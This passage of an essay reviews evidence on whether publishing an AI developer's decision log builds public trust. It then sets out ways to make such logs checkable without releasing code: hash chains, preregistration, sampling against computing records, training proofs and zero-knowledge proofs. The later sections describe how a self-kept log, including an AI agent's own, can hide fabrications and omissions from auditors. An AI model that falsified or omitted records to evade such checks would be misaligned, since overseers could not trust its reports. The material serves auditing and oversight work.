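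*Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, a paper on the experiment, concludes that decision-makers can make a closed process much more acceptable by carefully explaining the decision afterwards. This supports the case for companies publishing reasons without opening everything else. Showing the students the discussion worked better than explaining the decision afterwards only when they saw people listening to each other. The entry of 14 March, which ends R.K.'s objection with "We discussed this and the decision stands", might not show that kind of listening. If it doesn't, the company could gain as much acceptance by publishing a courteous rationale that doesn't mention R.K.

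The students judged whether a procedure was fair, though, not whether they trusted an institution. The researchers had also written the discussions, so the speakers could not become more guarded in front of a camera, as US central bankers did once they expected publication.

### Decisions that trade safety for something else

Openness had the opposite effect in a second experiment, about health care. De Fine Licht showed citizens newspaper articles in which health authorities stopped paying for in vitro fertilisation to spend more on psychiatric care for adolescents. Some articles described how doctors or politicians had made the decision, with or without advice from a panel of citizens. A control group that learned only what the decision was trusted health care institutions more than any other group, including people who read a favourable article in which the authorities had consulted the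 panel.

De Fine Licht and Naurin explain this with the taboo trade-off, an idea from the psychologists Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock. Governments have to weigh lives against money, for example when they decide how much to spend on road safety. Most people accept this in general but are upset when somebody does it explicitly.

De Fine Licht (2014) argued in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* that openness works less well for decisions about life, death or well-being. Business of Government (2014) describes the experiment, which had 1,032 participants. Some read about a plan to close a library and fund a nonprofit organisation instead, and others read about a plan to build pedestrian crossings instead of traffic barriers. When the process was fully open, people tended to accept the library decision even if they disagreed with it, but they were more willing to protest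 about the traffic decision. They were less likely to protest about traffic when they heard the reasons only afterwards.

The pathogen filter decision is much more like the traffic decision than the library one, and the trade-off is explicit in the log. On this evidence, publishing the raw entry could lose the company trust that a smoother explanation would have preserved.

That would be bad for the company but not necessarily for the public. If the company did drop a safety measure over a difference that might have been noise, people ought to trust it less. Similarly, *Seeing the State* (Bauhr, Grimes and Harring, 2010) found that in more corrupt countries, greater transparency went with lower political trust but more civic engagement. A comparison between countries can't establish that transparency caused either, but it would be odd to count the loss of trust in a corrupt government as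 a failure of transparency.

### Three Dutch regulators

A larger experiment separated the effect of giving reasons from the effect of giving any information at all. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues assigned each of 1,546 Dutch adults to read about the regulator for financial markets, health care or education. Before reading, 63% to 70% said they trusted each regulator to do its job well.

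Everyone read a short description of the regulator, and a control group read nothing more. Four other groups also read that the regulator had caught an organisation breaking the rules, given it a second chance and later punished it. The first group learned only these decisions. The second also learned about the process behind the punishment, such as hearings. The third also learned the main reason for the punishment, which was to protect vulnerable customers, patients or pupils. The fourth learned both the process and the reason.

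People who had read about the decisions trusted the regulator more than the control group did. Differences between the groups accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust. If the groups were equal in size, the published statistics imply a fairly small gap of about 0.35 standard deviations between the control group and everyone else.

Overall, people who learned only what the regulator did trusted it about as much as people who also learned why. The exception was the education regulator, which people who got the reason trusted about 0.28 standard deviations more than the other informed groups did. Participants also considered that regulator's decision the most difficult, so a justification may help most when people can see that the choice was hard. But with three regulators tested, a result this strong would appear for at least one of them about 5% of the time by chance.

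Even the overall gain may not come from openness. The control group read no story, while everyone else read about a regulator that eventually imposed a punishment, and participants generally approved of the punishment more than of the second chance. Some who read the story may have trusted the regulator more because they liked what it did.

No version significantly raised trust in the financial regulator. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to feel close to an agency whose work is abstract and technical. If so, the developer of a language model would probably have the same problem.

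### Access to an algorithm or an explanation of it

In an experiment published in 2023, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested something closer to the choice between publishing code and publishing reasons. People read about an algorithm that helped to refuse somebody a visa or to flag somebody for possible welfare fraud. He varied whether outsiders had access to the algorithm and whether the authorities explained its decision. Explaining the decision raised trust more than giving access did, although the effects were not consistent across the two cases.

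Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, repeated the experiment in China. Explanation again raised trust, so that result has now held in two countries. But access mattered too, contrary to the earlier claim that people care little about it. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* records the outcome as mixed.

These experiments also tested a different kind of explanation from the one in a log. A person refused a visa by an algorithm wants to know why. The entry of 14 March explains why engineers built a system in a certain way, a choice that affects readers less directly.

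People may also demand less transparency from the engineers than from the model. The supplement to *The Human Black-Box* reports three experiments, each with about 200 people, in which participants demanded more transparency from an algorithm than from a human making the same decision, such as a judge estimating whether a defendant would reoffend. The gaps ranged from 0.36 to 0.73 standard deviations. If the public feels the same way, it might press the invented company to explain the June model's answers without asking who dropped the filter.

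The public might ask for reasons after something goes wrong. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* reports three experiments with 1,135 people in China on AI in government. Participants cared most about accountability when the AI's decisions left them worse off. When the outcome was good, they cared more about whether the system was effective.

### Companies that say they explain their AI

*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) reports an experiment in which 600 people in Singapore each rated 40 short descriptions of imaginary AI companies. The researchers treated each person's first 13 ratings as practice, which left 16,200 ratings. A company with the worst description in every respect scored about 2.9. The table shows how much some better descriptions added to that score.

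| What the company does | Compared with | Added to the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fully explains how its AI works | Explaining nothing | 1.82 |
| Explains selectively | Explaining nothing | 0.87 |
| Considers the benefits to society and listens to customers | Doing neither | 1.52 |
| Follows international standards | Following its own standards | 0.62 |
| Builds AI that copes with many complex situations | AI that copes only with standard ones | 0.14 |

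Explaining the technology raised public trust 13 times as much as making it work in difficult conditions. When a company explained only selectively, trust rose a little less than half as much as with full explanation, so redactions may lose a company some trust. External standards raised trust about a third as much as full explanation.

However, participants in the experiment read one sentence stating that the company provided full explanations, not the explanations themselves, so the experiment measured the effect of a reputation for explaining. Prissé and colleagues note that nothing in the descriptions suggested ordinary people could understand these explanations, and conclude that explaining the technology in public seems to be enough to give people confidence.

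*Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) tested actual explanations by surveying representative samples in France, Germany and Italy about six systems used in areas such as health, finance and employment. Adding a plain explanation to a neutral description made people modestly more willing to let the system decide, but they remained worried about privacy. Actual explanations may therefore achieve less than a company's promise to provide them.

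No published experiment appears to have measured people's trust in an AI developer after showing them its reasoning log. The experiments described here also did not test system cards or outside reviews of AI companies, so they can't show which of the four positions would raise public trust the most.

### Open science and private money

Scientists who publish their data and methods offer another comparison. Tom Rosman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 504 people in Germany and ran an experiment with 588. Both studies provided some evidence that people trust research more if the scientists share their materials, data and code, but the experiment's results were less consistent. Hyunjin Song, David Markowitz and Samuel Taylor (2022) found that open practices increased trust among academics as well as the public.

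Rosman's team also expected openness to reduce people's distrust of company-funded research, but found no evidence that it did. This is discouraging for AI developers, since most of them are companies studying their own products. Both studies were about practices that include sharing data or materials, so they support open release at least as much as they support publishing reasons.

The results are worse for scientists who have to explain a failure. Tobias Wingen and colleagues (2020) found that people trusted psychology less after learning that many of its findings had not held up when other researchers repeated the studies. The team told people about reforms that had made the field more open, explained the failures, or reported that the results had since become more reliable. None of these significantly restored trust, although the team's studies were too small to rule out a slight benefit.

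### Hospitals that admit mistakes

Hospitals have fared better when admitting failure, at least with the people they harmed. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients when it had made a mistake, apologising and offering compensation where it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared legal claims against it before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007. The average monthly rate of new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters (36%), and the monthly rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 (65%).

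The study's design can't show that honesty caused the drop. Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study, and the hospitals had begun offering money at the same time as explanations. A later study of four Massachusetts hospitals partly addressed this by comparing them with similar hospitals that had no such programme. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, but most other measures did not change significantly. No hospital's legal position got worse.

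The hospitals admitted fault without attracting more lawsuits, which is useful evidence against the cautious lawyer's advice that the invented company write less down. It is weaker evidence about trust, because a patient who accepts compensation may still think badly of the hospital. The hospitals were also talking privately to patients who knew a good deal about what had happened to them, whereas most readers of an incident report know only what the company tells them.

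### Persuaded without learning anything

The most troubling conclusion, from a study of a Dutch police algorithm, is that explanations in any form increased trust. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested different explanations of the algorithm's recommendations. The second had 1,005 participants and used explanations that told people exactly what to do to get the result they wanted. The researchers suggested that people may be responding to the effort of explaining "regardless of the nature of this explanation".

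If that is right, the invented company could gain trust by publishing a log with bad reasons in it. Its communications staff would soon learn which entries readers liked and could encourage the engineers to write more like them. A survey might then show trust rising every year while the company's decisions got no better.

Because the company would control its own log, it could also keep awkward discussions out of it. De Fine Licht and Naurin call this window dressing and give an example from Sweden, where the constitution has guaranteed public access to official documents since the 18th century. Officials there have become used to settling sensitive matters in conversation rather than in writing. In 1994, a commission investigating how far Sweden had secretly cooperated with NATO during the Cold War had to go to London for some of the most important documents, because the archives in Stockholm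 had no copies.

Published reasons can still be useful, since readers found real flaws in Anthropic's and OpenAI's incident reports. But those readers included commentators who follow AI closely and members of Congress with staff. An average trust score can't show whether ordinary readers noticed the same flaws or were just impressed that the companies had explained themselves.

### An experiment with sound and flawed logs

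Researchers could test this by showing people some logs that deserve trust and some that don't. They would first train small models with and without a filter, so that they knew what had really happened. They would then write several pairs of logs, one sound and one flawed, about the decision to keep or drop the filter. In one flawed log, the team might drop the filter because of a two-point gap on a test with only 1,000 questions. In the sound version, the gap would come from 10,000 questions and several training runs. Another flawed log might give a false score or leave out a colleague's objection.

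The two logs in each pair should be equally long and include the same number of admitted minor mistakes. Half the logs of each kind should be well written and half clumsily written, since readers might otherwise favor a log for its prose. Other participants would read a short design rationale or a completed model card about the same decisions, and a control group would read only a description of the company.

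Besides asking readers how much they trust the company, the researchers could give each of them ten dollars to keep or to bet on whether the model would behave in a test as the company claimed. The question alone is not enough, because readers lose nothing by answering it carelessly, whereas they would lose money by betting on the wrong company.

If *T* is the average level of trust in a group, two results matter:

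rise in trust = (*T*(sound log) + *T*(flawed log)) ÷ 2 − *T*(no log)

discrimination = *T*(sound log) − *T*(flawed log)

The table gives three invented outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100, where the control group's trust is 40.

| Sound log | Flawed log | Rise in trust | Discrimination | What readers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | +20 | 0 | Believed everything |
| 60 | 30 | +5 | 30 | Judged the logs well |
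| 45 | 25 | −5 | 20 | Became more suspicious, mostly of the flawed log |

A company that measured only how much trust rose would prefer the first outcome, which is the worst of the three for the public. In the third, average trust falls, but the log helps people tell a careful company from a careless one.

The experiment would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that readers discriminate better with logs than with model cards by 0.2 standard deviations. That total comes from four groups of about 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 780 people each. It is three times the number in de Fine Licht's experiment on libraries and traffic. Fewer people would be enough if each person read several logs.

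Readers would probably notice the weak test most easily, if the log gave the number of questions. They would have almost no chance of noticing a missing objection. They might even prefer the log without the objection, because the team would appear to agree.

The researchers should test engineers as well as the general public, but they shouldn't assume that engineers will catch every mistake. *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020) describes an experiment on algorithms that support government decisions, in which even experienced people missed some mistakes. Another group of ordinary readers could see each log with an engineer's comments, since most people would hear about a real log from someone who had read it for them. If those readers could tell sound logs from flawed ones and readers without comments could not, a published log could still help the public, but only when a competent critic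 had read it.

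## How a log can be made checkable without releasing code

An engineer who read the invented company's log could warn the public that 1,000 questions were too few to justify dropping the pathogen filter, but could not tell whether somebody had rewritten the entry in August or whether the team had left out another test. Several methods would let outsiders check for such changes and omissions while the company kept its code and weights private, though none can show that two points on a benchmark was the team's real reason.

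### A chain of fingerprints

To make a commitment, a company uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that publishing the fingerprint proves the text existed by the date of publication.

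A company can protect a whole log by calculating each fingerprint partly from the one before:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ ‖ secretᵢ)

*H* is the hash function, ‖ joins texts end to end, and the secret is a random number. *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, uses a similar chain. The table shows three entries, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters.

| Date | Entry | Original fingerprint | After an edit in August |
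|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | We will keep the filter unless it costs more than three points. | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 14 March | We are dropping the filter. R.K. disagrees. | b920 | 15d8 |
| 16 March | The main run has started without the filter. | 4fa3 | 9e07 |

Every evening the company publishes the latest fingerprint, so on 16 March it publishes 4fa3. In August, after a user gets dangerous instructions from the model, somebody deletes "R.K. disagrees." from the 14 March entry. That changes the entry's fingerprint and therefore the one for 16 March, although nobody has touched the 16 March entry. A reviewer who recalculates the chain gets 9e07, which doesn't match the published 4fa3. The reviewer can then trace the change to the 14 March entry by checking the earlier daily fingerprints.

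The chain would be little use if the company kept it to itself. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, warns that whoever controls a log can rewrite it from any point and recalculate the rest. They can also delete the latest entries, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain. Somebody outside the company therefore has to hold the latest fingerprint and the number of entries. Public timestamping services already exist, although *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that they depend on a designated authority or group of operators. Publishing in several places would help. The team could still rewrite an entry on the day it was written, before publishing that evening's fingerprint.

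Short entries need the random secret because people can guess them. A journalist might suspect that the entry of 14 March said "keep the filter", "loosen the filter" or "drop the filter". Without a secret, they could calculate the fingerprint of each sentence and check which one matched. The previous fingerprint wouldn't prevent this, because it is public. With a secret of 128 random bits, the journalist would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible secrets for each sentence. The company reveals the secret when it publishes the entry. *Mandato* also commits to sensitive details separately, so a company could publish most of an entry and reveal a hidden name or setting later.

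A hash chain preserves a false test score as well as a true one, and if nobody records R.K.'s objection, the chain doesn't reveal the omission. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

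### Writing the rule down first

The 1 March entry is an example of advance registration, which makes it harder for a team to change its reasons to suit the results. The published fingerprint prevents the team from later claiming that its limit was one point. The company could register release criteria in the same way, for example by promising to hold back the June model if it gave usable answers to more than two of 200 dangerous requests.

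But somebody has to compare the rule with what happened, because scientists often depart from the plans they register. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials in advance. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 89 articles, nearly all about medicine, and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies differed from their registered plans in at least one primary outcome, the result that a study mainly sets out to measure. For secondary outcomes the figure was 50% to 75%. One trial of a brain treatment for tremor registered the severity of complications as its primary outcome, but its published primary outcome was the change in tremor. An AI company could similarly register a safety test and then report a test of usefulness.

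These figures don't measure concealment, because many of the articles did not record whether researchers had disclosed the changes or had registered their plans before starting. Smaller studies that did look at disclosure found that it was usually incomplete. *Comparing dream to reality* examined 27 preregistered psychology studies and found that all but two departed from their plans and only one disclosed every departure. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers, 28% of its sample, either followed their plans or disclosed all the changes.

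The problem persists. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 134 preregistered sports science papers with a hypothesis. For 93 of them (69%), the original registration contained a different hypothesis or none. Preregistered studies did confirm their hypotheses less often than other studies (45% versus 57%). Registration may have stopped some researchers from fitting their predictions to the results, but the difference was small and could have other causes.

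Departing from a plan can be the right decision. Bennett and colleagues planned to double-check a tenth of their data, but they found enough disagreements in the first check that they checked all of it, and they explained the change in their paper. The invented company could also change its plan and explain why if it discovered that its benchmark was faulty.

A fingerprint also can't prove that the team registered its limit before running the test. The team could have seen the two-point loss on 28 February and registered a convenient limit the next day. To rule that out, a reviewer needs to know when the test ran.

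### Sampling entries and finding missing ones

A reviewer doesn't need to check the whole log. If a proportion *p* of the entries are false and the reviewer checks *n* of them at random, the chance of meeting at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2% of a log's entries are false and the reviewer checks 150 at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95. This chance is about the same for a log of 5,000 entries as for one of 50,000. The company must publish the log's latest fingerprint before anyone draws the sample, or it could correct the chosen entries before the reviewer sees them.

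A reviewer may read a false entry without recognising it. If the reviewer would notice only half of the false entries, even after looking at test results and messages, the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78. Sampling is also a poor way to find a single important lie. If one entry in 5,000 is false, a sample of 150 has a 3% chance of including it. The reviewer should therefore read every entry about a release or a safety measure, and sample the others.

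Checking randomly chosen log entries can't reveal an entry that was left out. In Zhao's invented example, an AI agent's signed log shows three emails and passes every check, but the firm's mail server shows four. Zhao proves that such checks can't establish that a log is complete if the party under audit writes all the records. A company that did nothing wrong and one that broke its policy once but left that out can have identical logs, so a reviewer who sees only the logs can't tell the companies apart.

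The reviewer needs a second list that somebody keeps for another purpose. AI companies keep records of computing jobs because they have to share out their GPUs, and a company that rents its GPUs also gets bills. The entry of 14 March mentions two small test models. If the computing record shows three jobs, the extra one might be a run that crashed or a test of the looser filter, which the team said it had not tried. The reviewer can also draw 150 jobs at random from the record and look for each one in the log. If 2% of the jobs are missing from the log, the reviewer again has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The record would also show whether the team ran its test before registering the three-point limit.

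Computing records are more reliable if someone outside the company keeps them. They would not help a reviewer check R.K.'s objection, because arguing with a colleague uses no GPUs and so doesn't appear in them. The reviewer would have to read messages and talk to staff. An AI model could suggest where to look, as Claude did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

### Proofs about training

A reviewer might also want to confirm that the June model came from the data described in the log. Repeating the whole run would be very expensive, and *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two honest runs with different random starting weights end with different weights. A short stretch of the run can be repeated almost exactly, though, if the reviewer has the weights from its start and the data that came next.

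Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, used this in a method they call proof-of-training-data. The developer gives a checker the data, the code and the checkpoints, and the method then works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer calculates a random seed from the fingerprints of all the training documents. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one document would change both, which makes it very hard to invent a false history that ends in the same model.
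2. The checker tests the checkpoints on samples of the data. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just learned from, so each checkpoint should do best on the documents that the developer says came immediately before it.
3. The checker retrains a few suspicious or randomly chosen stretches and compares the weights.

The new tests use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting the retraining. But the method can miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few stretches of training. Because it requires the data to be known in advance, it also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts.

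Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record every training step in a signed chain during the run and replay a random 1% of the steps. With replay alone, a developer who altered 300 steps would have about a 95% chance of being caught (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Other checks compare the weights from one step to the next. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. It relies on the developer being unable to tamper with the disguised program that signs the records. The checker also needs at least the final weights, so an outside reviewer would have to do the checking for the private June model.

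### Proofs about a private model's answers

Zero-knowledge proofs could let the public check some claims without seeing the weights. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, then attaches a proof to an answer showing that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof in seconds, but producing it takes much longer because the company has to account for every intermediate number in exact arithmetic, which AI chips are not built for.

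The survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes one system that needs almost 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. It also lists a system from the company Attestable that handles 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one GPU. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but provable answers are becoming practical.

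Proving a whole training run is much harder. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At two minutes each, proving 100,000 steps would take 139 days, even though each step changes only a small addition to the model.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by proving how well a model performs instead of how the company trained it. The company commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so it can't tune the model to those questions. It then proves the result. Liang and colleagues estimate from tests of the main components that a proof for 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

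The invented company could use this to support its claim about the two-point loss. If its two test models were of the smaller size and each question needed one proof of about 50 seconds, 1,000 new questions would take

2 × 1,000 × 50 = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours on one GPU. The public could then confirm both scores without either set of weights. It still wouldn't know that the company had trained one of the models with the filter, which is a claim about training.

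A reviewer who is allowed to hold the weights can check which model the public is using with less computation, by rerunning inputs and comparing the answers. The answers often don't match exactly, because small rounding differences between computers can change them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same input in 1,000 attempts, even with its random choices turned off. In the paper's own method, the provider and the checker use the same random seed, and more than 98% of tokens then match. The method could almost always detect within 300 tokens that a provider had compressed the model's weights to save money.

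### Audrey Tang's proposal for replayable claims

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, proposed in 2026 that outsiders should be able to replay the tests behind a company's safety claims. Tang compares AI models with operating systems. Some publishers of operating systems let people confirm that two copies contain exactly the same components, whereas an AI company can change a model and keep its name. The proposal has three parts:

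1. The company includes a fingerprint in the name of each version it releases, and runs the model in a way that gives the same output every time.
2. It runs the tests for its system card in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the owner should not be able to tamper with. The environment keeps complete transcripts and signs a statement of what ran.
3. It deposits an identical copy of the model and commits in advance to when that copy will become public, for example once public models are at least as capable in every risk area that the company tracks.

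Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular answers. Afterwards, anyone with enough computing power could repeat the tests.

This would show readers of a system card whether the company tested the same model it released, which they can't tell now. But Xia and colleagues point out that trusted hardware requires trusting its manufacturer. The company could also test the June model on an ordinary computer, adjust it if it failed, and record only the successful attempt. Registering the tests in advance and checking the computing record would make that harder. The third part is in effect a delayed release of the weights, so a company that never wants to publish them would have to rely on the other two parts.

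### A specification for a credible log

The specification below is a synthesis. Nobody appears to have tested the whole combination, so the evidence is for its parts.

Much of the list of fields comes from *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which calls for companies to record approvals, exceptions and reasons alongside technical details. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds published fingerprints of the data, starting model and settings for each run. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* warns that comprehensive logging can produce terabytes of material and slow developers down, so this log covers decisions and leaves routine measurements to other systems.

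| Question | Rule | Support |
|---|---|---|
| What does an entry contain? | Its number and date, the decision, the options, the evidence with sample sizes and settings, the reason, any objections, who approved it, and any departure from an earlier rule. Entries about training runs add fingerprints of the data, starting model and settings. | Ojewale and colleagues; *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*; the studies of registration |
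| When does the team date it? | On the day of the decision. Rules for tests and releases come before the results. Corrections are new entries, and the company publishes a fingerprint and entry count every evening. | The research on hindsight bias; *BioFirewall* |
| Who may redact? | A named person who did not make the decision. An outside reviewer and the staff involved can read the full text. | METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports |
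| How does the company mark a redaction? | In place, with its length, the reason and a commitment to the hidden text. The reviewer states whether it affects the conclusions. | METR's redaction statements; California's rules on redaction; *Mandato* |
| When do sealed entries open? | On a date or event that the company names when it seals them, and within two years unless the reviewer publicly agrees to a delay. | Tang's proposal for the schedule; the two-year limit is a judgement |
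| Who checks for omissions? | An outside reviewer whose report the company cannot veto. The reviewer compares the log with computing records, interviews staff and lists the questions that the records could not settle. | Zhao; METR's reviews |

Under these rules, the 14 March entry would include the number of questions in the benchmark, and R.K. would write her own objection. The team would also have to explain why a two-point loss was too much when, two weeks earlier, it had been willing to accept a three-point loss.
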